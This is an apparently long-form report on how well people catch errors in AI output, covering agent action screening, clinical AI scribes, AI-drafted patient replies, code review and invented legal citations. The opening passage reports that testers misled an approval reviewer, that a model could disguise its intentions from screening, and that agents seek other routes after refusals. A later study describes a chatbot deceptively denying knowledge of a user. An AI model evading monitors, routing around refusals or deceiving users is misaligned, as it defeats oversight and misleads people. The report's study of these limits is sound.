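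Automatic screening reduces interruptions the most, but it also removes the most human judgement. Trębacz and colleagues report that Codex stops for human approval about 200 times less often with it. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a screening system with two stages. A quick filter blocks anything suspicious, including 8.5% of harmless actions, and a slower check then re-examines what the filter blocked. Together they block only 0.4% of harmless actions, but they miss 17% of the real cases in which the agent had overstepped. The test had only 52 such cases, so the true miss rate could easily be from about 9% to 30%.

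In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented to it. A user who asks an agent to "clean up" some work may not want it to overwrite the history. If they read the approval prompt, they would know at once whether they wanted this.

By the formula, only about 17% of alarms are real if one screened action in 1,000 is dangerous, even at a false alarm rate of 0.4%. But with screening, a false alarm no longer takes up a person's attention, because the agent gets the refusal and looks for a safer way to do the job. Claude Code turns to the user after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session. However, some practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* felt that an agent was overreaching when it sought another route after a refusal.

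Neither company presents screening as a guarantee. Testers at OpenAI found ways to mislead the reviewer into approving commands, and Trębacz and colleagues add that the reviewer would not protect against a model that deliberately disguised its intentions. Anthropic says screening should not replace careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure. One engineer quoted in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* uses screening for all his own coding but switches to manual approval when the agent reviews a colleague's work for him.

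The prompts that remain should describe what an action will do as well as show the command. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests also showing whether the user could undo it. A user who can't read every request closely could then start with those for irreversible actions.

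## Why errors in AI-generated text are hard to find

A good permission prompt can describe one action in a sentence, but a report or clinical note makes dozens of claims. Someone who reads every word attentively may still be unable to tell which are false.

### Verification cost

Establishing whether an output is right takes time, effort and knowledge, and reading it is often the smallest part of the work. To confirm one figure in a report, a reviewer may have to find the source, work out how it defines the figure and compare the two. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era* (2026) points out that an author structures an argument once, but everyone who wants to verify it has to reconstruct it. Language models have made the writing easy, but the reconstruction still takes work.

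Reviewers can miss errors because they lack either knowledge or time. Participants in hackathons, which are short programming contests, described both problems in *Quick Build, Careful Check?* (2026). They couldn't reliably judge whether the AI's output was correct in fields they did not fully understand. When they could judge it, checking took time from the few hours they had to build and present their projects. A longer deadline would solve only the lack of time.

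A simple model shows why trying harder may not help much. Suppose a text makes n claims, each takes t minutes to check, and the reviewer has B minutes, which is less than the n × t needed to check everything. If the reviewer picks claims at random and recognises a share s of the errors among those they check, then

catch rate = s × B/(n × t)

If a report contains 60 claims and each takes two minutes to check, a full check takes two hours. A reviewer with 20 minutes can check ten claims. If they recognise 90% of the errors in those ten, they catch 15% of the errors in the report. Recognising every error in the ten would raise that only to 17%, whereas halving the time per check would raise it to 30%. Real reviewers do better because they recognise some errors on sight and can guess which claims are risky. But the limit still applies to errors that look plausible and take work to disprove.

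The effort of checking AI output seems to affect how much people engage with it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes experiments in which participants engaged more with checking when it took less effort or when the consequences of an error were more obvious. *The Verification Bottleneck* (2026) cites a survey in which 46% of the scientists who said AI saved them time spent more than a quarter of that time checking its output. Clinicians surveyed for *Trusted but Not Fully Verified* reported verifying about 70% of AI-drafted content on average. They may have skipped the passages least likely to be wrong, or they may have been complacent, and the survey results don't show which.

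### Text compared with an instrument panel

Engineers can mark the normal range on a gauge in advance, so an operator who sees the pointer in the red zone knows that something needs attention. Text has no normal range to mark, so a dose of 40 mg looks as normal on the page as 4 mg, and the reader has to know which one the patient should get. *The Checking Problem* (2026) concludes that a tool that doesn't signal its confidence gives reviewers no basis for checking only part of its output.

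Readers tend to judge accuracy by the quality of the writing. This may work fairly well with a human author, whose confusion often shows in the prose, but a language model can write a false sentence as smoothly as a true one. *For the record* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 57 studies of software that drafts clinical records, including AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and write the note. The notes scored higher for organisation and readability than for accuracy.

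Omissions are even harder to find, because a note without a symptom looks complete. On an instrument panel, a dead gauge is visible because every reading has a labelled place. *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology* (Biro, 2025) reports a test of two commercial scribes on scripted consultations, in which 31 of 44 draft notes contained errors and 88 of the 127 errors were omissions. A doctor can recognise an invented diagnosis by reading it, but to notice a missing symptom has to remember that the patient mentioned it, perhaps after seeing several other patients. *AI Scribe Safety* (Sorin and Klang, 2026) adds that an omission can spread after the doctor signs the note, because later notes, referrals and other AI tools reuse the text.

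O'Kane and colleagues report hallucinations in 1.47% of note sentences and omissions for 3.45% of transcript sentences. Reviewers classed 44% of the hallucinations and 16.7% of the omissions as capable of major harm. At these rates, a consultation with 200 transcript sentences and a 50-sentence note would have about 0.3 major hallucinations and 1.2 major omissions on average. So although a single hallucination is more likely to be dangerous, omissions could easily account for most of the dangerous errors.

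Not every omission is a mistake, however. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* found six omissions in 50 AI drafts and compared those drafts with notes that six physicians had written by hand for the same cases. In 21 of the 36 handwritten notes, the physician had left out the same item. A count of omissions can therefore make an AI draft look worse than the document it replaces.

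Checking can also take as much knowledge as writing. *Ironies of Generative AI* (Simkute, Tankelevitch et al., 2024) reports this problem in user studies of coding assistants. Programmers said they had no intuition about where a bug might be in code they hadn't written, and some gave up on it. Others dealt with the volume of suggestions by scanning for familiar keywords and structures, which is quick but can't reveal logic errors. The paper compares this with older automation, which also moved people from doing a task to evaluating the result with less awareness of the context.

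They identify three other ways in which generative AI can waste its users' time. It adds new jobs, such as writing prompts and adapting the output; it interrupts people with suggestions; and it tends to make easy tasks easier and hard tasks harder. The last of these directly affects verification, because repetitive code is easy to write and check, while the complex code that would take longest to write by hand also takes longest to review. In a 2022 experiment they describe, programmers using GitHub's Copilot failed to finish their tasks more often than those using ordinary autocomplete, and those who did finish were no faster. Today's models are far better, so the result is weak evidence about current productivity, but people still have to understand code they did not write.

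In extreme cases, the reviewer cannot check the text at all. A physician interviewed for *Implementation Evaluation of an AI Scribing Tool in the Ambulatory Setting* assumed that the AI scribe accurately recorded consultations in languages the physician didn't speak.

### What a reader can do that an operator cannot

A reader has some large advantages over the refinery operators at Milford Haven. The reader can pause, reread, look something up or ask a colleague. A reader who already has the relevant knowledge may need only seconds to check. One draft in the emergency department study described a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians removed the passage, and the one who left it in was the least experienced.

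*What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* analysed notes from 200 consultations and found far more edits to clinical facts, such as orders (40.0%) and symptoms (30.3%), than to language style (7.2%). This is good evidence that clinicians check a draft's substance as well as its wording, but it can't show how many errors they missed, because an unnoticed error produces no edit.

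Most of these advantages still take time to use. In principle, a reviewer can check every claim against a source, but a clinician with 30 notes to sign will not do so.

### How many errors people remove from clinical notes

Reviewers miss errors in human work too, so the catch rate for AI text needs a comparison. The most useful one comes from medical dictation before generative AI. Zhou, Blackley and colleagues (2018), in *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software*, followed 217 notes through three stages. Software transcribed the physician's dictation, a professional transcriptionist corrected the text, and the physician reviewed and signed it. The researchers compared each version with their own careful transcription of the recording.

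| Version of the note | All errors | Clinically significant errors | Notes with a clinically significant error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition | 8,161 | 468 | 63.6% |
| After the transcriptionist | 461 | 41 | 14.7% |
| Signed by the physician | 328 | 21 | 7.8% |

O'Kane and colleagues cite the fall from 63.6% to 7.8% as evidence that human review makes a meaningful difference. It does, but most of the improvement came from the transcriptionists, who edit such text for a living. They reduced the number of clinically significant errors by 91%, and the physicians then reduced the remainder by 49%. An AI scribe's draft usually goes straight to the clinician, without the first and more effective of these checks.

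The 49% figure is a rough baseline for professionals checking text that another person has already corrected. It may understate how well physicians can check text, because the transcriptionists had presumably removed the easiest errors. Physicians also signed a median of more than 23 hours after the corrected text came back, so many of them were relying on memory.

Reviewers can miss errors even under ideal conditions. Zhou and colleagues had two trained annotators mark errors by comparing the text with the correct transcription. On a sample of 33 notes, each missed about 22% of the errors the other found, though most of the errors that only one of them found were minor changes to ordinary words.

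At the University of California, Davis, 31 physicians tried an AI scribe in the summer of 2024 and rated 356 of its drafts (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026, *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*). They found omissions in 18% of the drafts and hallucinations in 11.5%, and judged that 5.3% contained an error with a risk of serious harm, such as a false statement that the patient had diabetes. The true share of omissions may be higher, since the physicians could report only those they remembered.

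Physicians changed nothing in 14.9% of the 960 notes with data on editing. They may still have read those notes, because 68% of the rated drafts had no problem to correct. The average share of words that each physician edited ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%. Differences between specialties could explain some of this range, but a hospital would benefit from finding out why its lightest editors change so little.

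### Faulty replies to patients

In 2025, Joshua Biro, who also led the scribe test, and colleagues measured more directly how often reviewers catch errors. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, they gave 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply to edit and "send". Four of the drafts contained errors. On average, the physicians missed 66.6% of the faulty drafts, and only one addressed all four. Afterwards, 90% agreed that the drafts were trustworthy and 75% that they were safe to use.

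Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes errors in four AI-drafted replies to patients. One draft misspelled the name of a drug, and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. A third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug. These errors take very different amounts of effort to find. A physician can see the misspelling on the page, but has to look up current guidance to check the vaccine advice. To catch the last two errors, the physician has to read the patient's message and make a diagnosis, which is most of the work of writing the reply.

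Between 35% and 45% of the physicians sent the faulty drafts unedited. Since at least 65% missed each error, at least a fifth must have edited the draft without correcting the error. These physicians were evidently engaged with the draft, so simple inattention doesn't explain their misses well. Automation bias may have contributed, because a plausible diagnosis was already on the screen.

The catch rate of one in three is lower than the 49% for signed notes, but the tasks differed. The physicians who signed notes had dictated them and knew what they had meant to say, while a drafted reply contains someone else's reasoning. All 20 physicians in the message experiment worked from drafts, so the experiment can't show how many would have missed the ketoacidosis when writing for themselves. No real patient depended on the reply, which may have made the physicians less careful. On the other hand,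 two in nine drafts were faulty, and people usually miss a larger share of errors when errors are rarer.

### When editing costs more than writing

A reviewer who finds the problems still has to fix them. Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, estimated this work at Dartmouth by using software to compare AI drafts with clinicians' own replies, sentence by sentence. Let P be the share of the draft that matches the clinician's reply, and R the share of the clinician's reply that the draft already contains. They combine the two in a score,

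edit-F1 = 2PR/(P + R)

and interpret it as the proportion of editing that the draft saves. The best commercial model they tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro with guidance on what to include, scored 0.26, with a P of 0.20 and an R of 0.43. On average, then, a clinician who wanted exactly their own reply would delete four-fifths of the draft and still have to write more than half of the message.

A draft can score low without being wrong, because the score partly measures how much competent doctors differ. One clinician's reply scored only 0.24 when used as the draft for another. This variation is another way in which a text lacks a normal range. Newer models might also do better.

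The most worrying difference was that the drafts left out questions about symptoms. Small models without special guidance asked about symptoms in 2% of drafts, while clinicians did so in 36% of their replies. The same models offered a medical assessment in 89% of drafts, compared with 34% for clinicians. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* gives the example of a 32-year-old woman who took an acid reflux drug and complained of constant nausea. The AI suggested telling her that the medication might require some changes to her diet. A physician instead asked whether she might be pregnant. A reviewer who checked each sentence of the draft for accuracy could approve all of it without thinking to ask about pregnancy.

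No clinician edited drafts in this study, so it did not measure time saved. Tim Burdick, a physician and one of its authors, guesses that doctors would benefit substantially only if they edited less than 30% of a message. In research at New York University, using a draft cut the time spent on a reply by about 20 seconds, or 7%, according to TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times*.

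Clinicians can easily lose the time that AI drafts save them by reading drafts they don't use. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) examined the records of 75 staff at a large New York health system and found that they used 19.4% of drafts. If a clinician uses one draft in five and saves 20 seconds on it, spending five seconds on each of the other four cancels the gain. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* also found that measured time savings were inconsistent, though many clinicians felt less burdened.

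Checking the patient's record even once could take a busy clinician the whole 20 seconds that a draft saves. The employer introduced the drafts to save time, and they do so most reliably when clinicians check them least.

### Why ordinary checks miss silent defects

The experiment in *Looks Fine to Me* shows why reviewers may miss errors in code even though they can run it, which should make it easier to verify than prose. Each of 36 people used a coding agent for six short Python tasks, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent produced one correct program, one with a defect that made the supplied tests fail, and one that passed them despite a defect. The instructions warned that the tests covered only basic functions.

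Participants fixed 10 of the 36 silent defects in the first round and 18 of 35 in the second. Their success depended heavily on which defect it was.

| What the faulty program did | Input that would expose it | Fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored refunds instead of subtracting them | A charge and an equal refund | 9 of 12 |
| Treated "HIIT" and "hiit" as different tags | The same tag in capitals and lower case | 6 of 12 |
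| Kept the first waiting-list request it came across, not the earliest | An earlier request further down the list | 5 of 11 |
| Kept a machine's first listed reading, not its latest | Readings out of time order | 4 of 12 |
| Dropped people from their second class | One person in two classes | 3 of 12 |
| Merged back-to-back classes into one | A class that starts exactly when another ends | 1 of 12 |

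Running the supplied example again exposes none of these defects, because the researchers designed them to pass the standard tests. Asking the agent to "check" its code is also a weak method if neither the person nor the agent has identified what could be wrong. Even a sensible test can miss a defect. In the refund task, a test with cancelled charges would pass because the program handled cancellations correctly. The reviewer has to think of a case in which the faulty program and a correct one would give different answers.

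Most of the failed attempts never produced output that revealed the defect. Participants did some checking beyond the compulsory tests in 65 of the 71 attempts, but they examined a risk specific to the task in only 40 and produced output that revealed the defect in only 35. They recognised the defect in 30 of those 35 attempts and fixed it in 26. They fixed two more defects by other routes.

People were no more likely to do extra checks in the second round, but they recognised the defect 54% of the time, up from 31% in the first. They had seen their first-round results between rounds, and one participant said this suggested there might be traps. Better checks are a more plausible explanation for the improvement than more checks, though practice may also have helped.

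The share of silent defects that participants fixed also rose with programming skill, from 17% for beginners to 39% for intermediate programmers and 57% for advanced programmers, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Participants usually did not realize when they had failed. After 34 of the 43 misses (79%), they rated their confidence that the program met all its requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5.

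Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects in tasks that came right after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when a correct task came between. Those 11 attempts came from only six people. Overall, participants fixed about 40% of silent defects whether the task came before or after the visible failure in its round, but everyone had already seen a failure by the second round, which makes that comparison less clear. A short-lived effect of visible failures is plausible and fits what participants said in interviews, but a larger experiment could easily find a smaller one.

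### Invented citations in court

People also miss errors that are easy to check. A lawyer can usually find out within minutes whether a case exists, and a court may penalise one who cites a case that doesn't, yet people still file documents with invented cases. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) profiles Damien Charlotin, who keeps a database of court decisions involving such material. According to *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026), a British list kept by the barrister Matthew Lee reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases on 28 October 2026.

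Other counts use different definitions. Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026) reports that the Bureau of Investigative Journalism found at least 25 cases in England and Wales in 2026 with undisclosed AI use or other AI problems, including AI-generated witness statements and fictitious law. In one case, a barrister in a £16 million dispute between oil companies relied on a ruling that an AI system had made up.

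A confirmed fake citation may not come from AI. On 4 December 2026, the Nebraska Supreme Court found two fictitious cases in a criminal appeal brief. The lawyer admitted not checking enough but denied that generative AI had written the passage, and the court did not determine where the cases came from. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026) reports that a commercial tracker still listed the appeal among 48 supposedly documented AI incidents. Such totals can't be used to calculate the share of invented citations that reviewers miss, because nobody knows how many people remove before filing.

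An easy check only helps if someone thinks to do it. A precise case name and date look like the result of research, so a reader may assume that somebody has already looked the case up. People may also not realise that they are reading AI output. A Guardian report quoted in *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (guestposter, 2026) describes a senior Crown prosecutor who cited a nonexistent case, apparently from an AI answer that appeared during an internet search. The report also attributes most of the year's AI-related errors to people without legal qualifications who were representing themselves. They may not know how to look up a case, so a check that is easy for a barrister can be hard for them.

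Confirming that a case exists does not show that a brief describes it accurately. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Delaware dispute in which the defendants pointed out fabricated quotations and invented legal propositions in the plaintiffs' brief. The plaintiffs' lawyers admitted using AI without verifying the citations and filed a correction the next day, which removed the quotation marks but kept the false descriptions of what the cases decided. Correcting those descriptions would have required reading the cases, which is much more work than deleting quotation marks.

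## Showing reviewers where to look

Some claims, like the false descriptions in the Delaware brief, take far more work to check than others, and a reviewer short of time needs to know which claims are worth that work. Designers have tried displaying the AI's confidence, highlighting doubtful passages, adding explanations or links to sources, slowing the reviewer down, and using a second AI. Several of these aids can also make people agree with the AI more often, whether or not it is right.

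### Calibrated trust

Calibrated trust is reliance that matches how likely the system is to be right in the case at hand. The idea dates to at least 2004, when John Lee and Katrina See defined appropriate reliance as trust calibrated to what a system can objectively do, according to *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025).

Telling people to trust AI more, or less, changes only how readily they flag drafts. Suppose 100 of 1,000 drafts are wrong, and a reviewer who can't tell which ones approves 900 at random. On average, one in ten of the approved drafts will be wrong. If the reviewer approves only 700 after a talk about AI's mistakes, that share stays the same. To lower it, the reviewer must be able to tell correct drafts from wrong ones.

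Reviewers who know only an AI's average reliability still don't know where to look. If the AI is right 90% of the time, an office can work out how much checking is worth paying for, but the reviewer can't tell which drafts are the roughly ten in a hundred likely to be wrong.

Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu, in *Appropriate reliance on GenAI*, define appropriate reliance by outcome, as accepting correct outputs and rejecting incorrect ones. They also describe Fok and Weld's 2023 objection that an unsure person who is right 60% of the time acts sensibly by following an AI that is right 99.999% of the time, even on the rare occasion when the AI is wrong. That is a fair defence of the person, who nevertheless misses the error. To judge an aid, it helps to compare how often people agree with the AI when it is right and when it is wrong. A good aid widens the gap between these two rates, whereas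 one that only raises trust increases both.

### Stated confidence

A model can attach a number to its answer, such as "80% confident". The number is calibrated if answers with that label are right 80% of the time. But a model that is right 90% of the time and labels every answer "90% confident" is perfectly calibrated, and a reviewer can't use its labels to decide which answers to check first.

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, measured how well a model's stated confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. Their measure is the chance that a right answer has higher stated confidence than a wrong one, which is 0.5 if stated confidence is useless. It was 0.73 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.68 for Gemini 3 Flash. A reviewer who started with the least confident answers would find errors faster than by picking at random, but would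 still miss many errors stated with high confidence.

Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested whether such numbers help people. They gave 192 graduates without medical jobs eight difficult medical questions, each with an AI answer. Half of the answers were wrong. People could follow links or search the web before deciding. Depending on their group, they saw no confidence information, one score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the reasoning, or words shaded by the model's uncertainty about them.

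| Confidence display | Agreed when the AI was right | Agreed when it was wrong | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.7% | 51.7% | 31.0 |
| One score for the answer | 76.6% | 55.1% | 21.5 |
| A score for each step | 82.0% | 51.9% | 30.1 |
| Shaded words | 88.6% | 57.3% | 31.3 |

No display noticeably widened the gap or significantly changed accuracy, and the narrower gap with a single score could be due to chance. Shaded words raised overall agreement with the AI from 67.4% to 73.0%, so people relied on it more after seeing where it was unsure. With scores for each step, people searched the web for 25% of questions instead of 34%, perhaps because they felt the answers had already been checked.

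The scores came from GPT-4o mini, a small and now old model, and better scores might help more. The displays differed in graphic design as well as level of detail, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of the two.

An AI's confidence may be more useful for deciding which answers people should review than for displaying beside each answer. Jain and colleagues built an AI fact-checker and ran it 50 times on each of 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models. They measured its confidence as the share of runs that agreed. The fact-checker judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly, compared with 80.6% for a majority vote of human raters. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or less, the raters were right 71.3% of the time and the fact-checker 60.5%. Using the raters' verdicts for those 280 sentences and the fact-checker's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

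By these figures, reviewers under this arrangement would not see about 125 of the fact-checker's roughly 236 errors, because those errors were among the 1,638 sentences left to the machine. An office that divides its work this way should also have people check a random sample of the confident answers.

### Highlighted passages

The usual way to highlight doubtful text is to mark words that the model gave a low probability when it wrote them. But a low probability may only mean that several other words would have worked as well. Passi and colleagues describe experiments from 2023 that had mixed results. People who used a language model to research cars were more than twice as accurate with highlights, especially when the model had made an error. In a study of programmers, highlighting improbable code did not help, but highlighting the parts they would probably need to edit helped them work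 faster and write better code.

Highlights can also draw attention away from everything else. If a share q of the errors falls inside the highlights, and readers catch a share h₁ of the errors inside and h₂ of those outside, then

catch rate = q × h₁ + (1 − q) × h₂

Suppose readers catch half of all errors without highlights, and highlights raise the catch rate to 90% for errors inside them but lower it to 20% for errors outside them. If the highlights cover 70% of the errors, the overall catch rate rises to 69%. If they cover only 30%, it falls to 41%. In this example, highlighting lowers the overall catch rate unless it covers at least 43% of the errors.

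*SpanUQ* (2026), which presents a tool for estimating uncertainty passage by passage, warns that readers may assume unhighlighted text has passed a check. Methods that compare repeated answers show the least uncertainty when a model makes the same false claim every time, so that error would go unhighlighted and look verified. Omissions also go unmarked because they leave no words to highlight.

Some highlights mark support instead of doubt. *HoT* (Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues, 2025) had models colour the facts in an answer to match the places in the question they came from. Sixty-three students had up to two minutes to judge whether each answer to an arithmetic or reading question was right. The colours cut the average time from 62 seconds to 47. With colours, students accepted more of the right answers (84.5%, up from 78.8%) but recognised fewer of the wrong ones (54.8%, down from 72.2%).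 With about 30 students in each group, the improvement on right answers could easily be chance, but the loss on wrong ones probably isn't.

At these rates, if 100 of 1,000 answers were wrong, students would reject about 51 fewer right answers and miss about 17 more errors. Overall accuracy would rise by more than three percentage points, even though people using the tool to catch errors would catch fewer. Nguyen and colleagues also expect a net gain in accuracy on realistic data.

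### Explanations and links to sources

An explanation should let a reviewer spot a flaw in the reasoning, but a language model can explain a wrong answer as fluently as a right one. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) had 308 people answer factual questions that most people had got wrong in a pilot study. Participants had help from a fictitious AI system that was right half the time. To prepare the materials, the researchers asked ChatGPT to explain why the correct answer to each question was correct, and then why the incorrect answer was correct.

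| What came with the answer | Agreed when the AI was right | Agreed when it was wrong | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 |
| Links to sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | +5.2 |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% | +3.0 |

Explanations made people more likely to agree with the AI's answers, both right and wrong. Agreement rose more for right answers, so average accuracy improved here. Explanations also discouraged further questions. When the AI was wrong and gave no links, an explanation cut the share of people likely to ask a follow-up question from 65% to 28%.

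Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves within a single paragraph. One began with the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People still agreed with wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83.3% when it was consistent.

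Links alone produced the largest gap between agreement with right and wrong answers, raising agreement by six points when the AI was right and lowering it by ten when it was wrong. Yet 189 of the 308 people never clicked a link. When the AI was wrong, people who opened a source answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had links but opened none. Careful people may be more likely to click, which could explain some of this difference.

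Some participants said that an answer seemed more credible simply because it had links. The links in the experiment were real and mostly accurate, but an invented or irrelevant link could be just as reassuring to someone who doesn't open it.

The best version depends on the reviewer's task. If the AI were right 90% of the time and people behaved as in the table, an explanation with links would give the highest overall accuracy, 74%, compared with 69% for links alone. Reviewers would still catch the most errors with links alone.

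### Deliberate friction

Timers and compulsory checklists slow people down before they accept an answer, in the hope that they will think first. The Communications of the ACM article *Accepting AI’s Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* reports that in an experiment several years ago by Buçinca and colleagues, people already inclined to reason things through benefited most. These measures may therefore do the least for the reviewers who most need them. The psychologist Giuseppe Riva, quoted in the article, expects people to abandon demanding systems in routine work, though professionals in medicine or law may put up with them.

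A pause may be more useful if reviewers have something specific to do during it. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Nudge Users to Catch Generative AI Errors* describes a field experiment at the consulting firm Accenture, where business researchers used a tool that highlighted possible errors and omissions in AI text. Their accuracy increased, and they did not take significantly longer. Because the tool also pointed to likely mistakes, the experiment does not show that delay alone helps.

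A timer delays every item, including the correct ones. Ten seconds on each of 200 drafts adds 33 minutes, and if 2% of the drafts are wrong, only four contain errors to find. Reviewers can also wait for the timer to finish without reading, and a manager looking at the time spent per draft would mistake this for careful reading.

### A second AI as the reviewer's assistant

Another AI system can read the output first and point out possible problems. Passi and colleagues report that in a 2022 experiment, AI critiques helped people find 50% more mistakes in AI-written summaries. Shi and colleagues note that in 2024, a system called CriticGPT improved individual reviewers' work, but a reviewer with CriticGPT did no better than CriticGPT alone.

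Jain and colleagues studied how such an assistant should present its findings. They took the sentences where the AI fact-checker was least confident and compared unaided raters with groups that saw nine versions of its work. Some versions included its verdict, reasoning or confidence, while others showed only search results or quoted evidence.

Raters who saw the evidence, reasoning and verdicts did best when the fact-checker was right, with 84% to 86% accuracy, compared with 71.3% for unaided raters. When the fact-checker was wrong, they did significantly worse than unaided raters. Showing raters arguments for two opposing verdicts avoided this harm but didn't help when the fact-checker was right.

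Search results with quoted evidence and no verdict were the only version that helped when the fact-checker was right and did no harm when it was wrong. Accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3% when the fact-checker was right, and was 64.0% compared with 61.5% when it was wrong, a difference that could be due to chance. This is probably because raters still had to decide for themselves what the evidence meant. They could still be misled by the AI's choice of quotations, even though the quotations were genuine.

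The benefit did not last. When Jain and colleagues returned to the same pool of raters, who by then had more practice, unaided accuracy on the full set had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Evidence no longer made a significant difference, and the version with reasoning, verdicts and confidence now reduced accuracy. An aid that helps new reviewers may reduce their accuracy once they are experienced, so an employer would have to retest it periodically.

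### Overall accuracy can hide lost corrections

In October 2026 Shi and colleagues reported a much broader test, with 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 items from eight datasets. People judged, for example, whether a chatbot's message was deceptive, whether a household robot should refuse a task, or which answers to a question about a culture were true. Three people judged each item unaided, three with one form of assistance, and three with another. The most common answer in each group of three counted as the group's answer.

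In one form of assistance, called Top-N, Claude Sonnet 4.6 offered up to three possible answers, each with a short rationale. The answers appeared in random order and without confidence scores, to discourage people from defaulting to the model's top answer. Group accuracy appeared almost unchanged, at 62.5% without help and 61.7% with it.

That average combines two large changes in opposite directions. Sonnet's own answers were right on 65.3% of the items. If a₁ is the group's accuracy on those items and a₀ its accuracy on the rest, then

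group accuracy = 0.653 × a₁ + 0.347 × a₀

Without help, accuracy was 36.7% on the items Sonnet got wrong (a₀), so accuracy on the items it got right (a₁) was (62.5 − 0.347 × 36.7)/0.653, or about 76%. With help, a₀ was 20.6%, so a₁ was (61.7 − 0.347 × 20.6)/0.653, or about 83.5%. Per 1,000 items, the assisted groups gave about 48 more right answers where Sonnet was right and about 56 fewer where it was wrong.

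In the other form, iterative subtask delegation, Gemini 3 Flash divided each question into smaller ones, answered those it was confident about, and left the rest to the person. The table compares each method with the accuracy of the model that provided the help.

| Group accuracy | Top-N (Sonnet): unaided | Top-N: assisted | Subtasks (Gemini): unaided | Subtasks: assisted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All items | 62.5% | 61.7% | 62.5% | 64.5% |
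| Model right | about 76% | about 83.5% | about 78% | about 89% |
| Model wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% | 36.2% | 21.8% |

When an AI's answer stands unless a reviewer objects, the reviewer adds value by correcting errors. Although subtask delegation looks best in the top row, the assisted groups corrected far fewer errors. They also rejected fewer right answers, which saves time but doesn't improve the AI's output. On detailed plans for unsafe household tasks, group accuracy was 89.7% without help, 81.2% with Top-N and 84.9% with subtask delegation, while accuracy on safe plans rose with help.

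Offering alternatives did not make people choose among them carefully. When Sonnet's preferred answer was wrong but another on the list was right, people who picked from the list chose the right one only 11% of the time in the deception dataset and 16% of the time in a dataset about users' preferences. Subtask delegation often left people little to do. In the dataset on cultures, Gemini filled in 96% of the subtasks, so people were again mostly reviewing its answers.

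One example shows how a rationale can steer people. A chatbot told a user that their demographic was statistically less likely to have eating disorders, which presumed that the user was male. It then denied having any information about the user's gender. All three unaided raters recognised the denial as deceptive. Two of the three raters who had Top-N answered that it wasn't, after seeing a rationale that called the denial truthful, even though the correct answer was also on their screens. Shi and colleagues picked this case from the items with the largest effects, so it does not show how common the problem is.

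The lost corrections matter because people and models tend to make different mistakes. On 12.7% of the 3,957 items, the unaided group was right and Sonnet was wrong. Someone who always knew which of the two to believe would have been right on 78.0% of the items, compared with 65.3% for Sonnet alone. Nobody has found a reliable way to know which to believe. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of datasets, confidence measures and models, and even the best rule for each combination was on average 0.3 points less accurate than the better of the two sources alone.

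Shi and colleagues caution that their comparisons don't establish whether the assistance caused these changes. They collected the judgements in separate studies in July and August 2026 and have no record of assigning people at random. Some groups were also small. Just 11 people made all the unaided judgements about household robots, roughly 175 each, so the lower accuracy on unsafe plans could partly reflect who took part.

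The advice people received may also have been worse than the models' measured accuracy suggests. On two factual datasets, the models could search the web when Shi and colleagues tested them alone, but not when they assisted people. This might explain why group accuracy on one of these datasets was 26.3 points lower with Top-N than without it. However, Nguyen and colleagues randomly assigned people and found a similar loss on wrong answers, which makes a causal effect more plausible.

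An office that tries out an aid should therefore measure accuracy separately on right and wrong outputs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall as large as the one from 36.7% to 20.6%, it would need reviews of about 120 wrong outputs with the aid and another 120 without it. If the AI errs on 2% of drafts, collecting those 240 wrong outputs would take about 12,000 ordinary drafts, so most offices would have to plant errors deliberately.

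## When human review counts as a safeguard

Organisations often promise that a person reviews their AI's output before anyone acts on it. Without a test using known errors, that promise rests on an argument. For the reviewer to stop an error, five premises have to be true:

1. The reviewer can see evidence of the error.
2. The reviewer attends to that evidence.
3. The reviewer has the knowledge and time to judge it.
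4. The reviewer has the authority to reject the output.
5. The reviewer does not make the same mistake as the AI.

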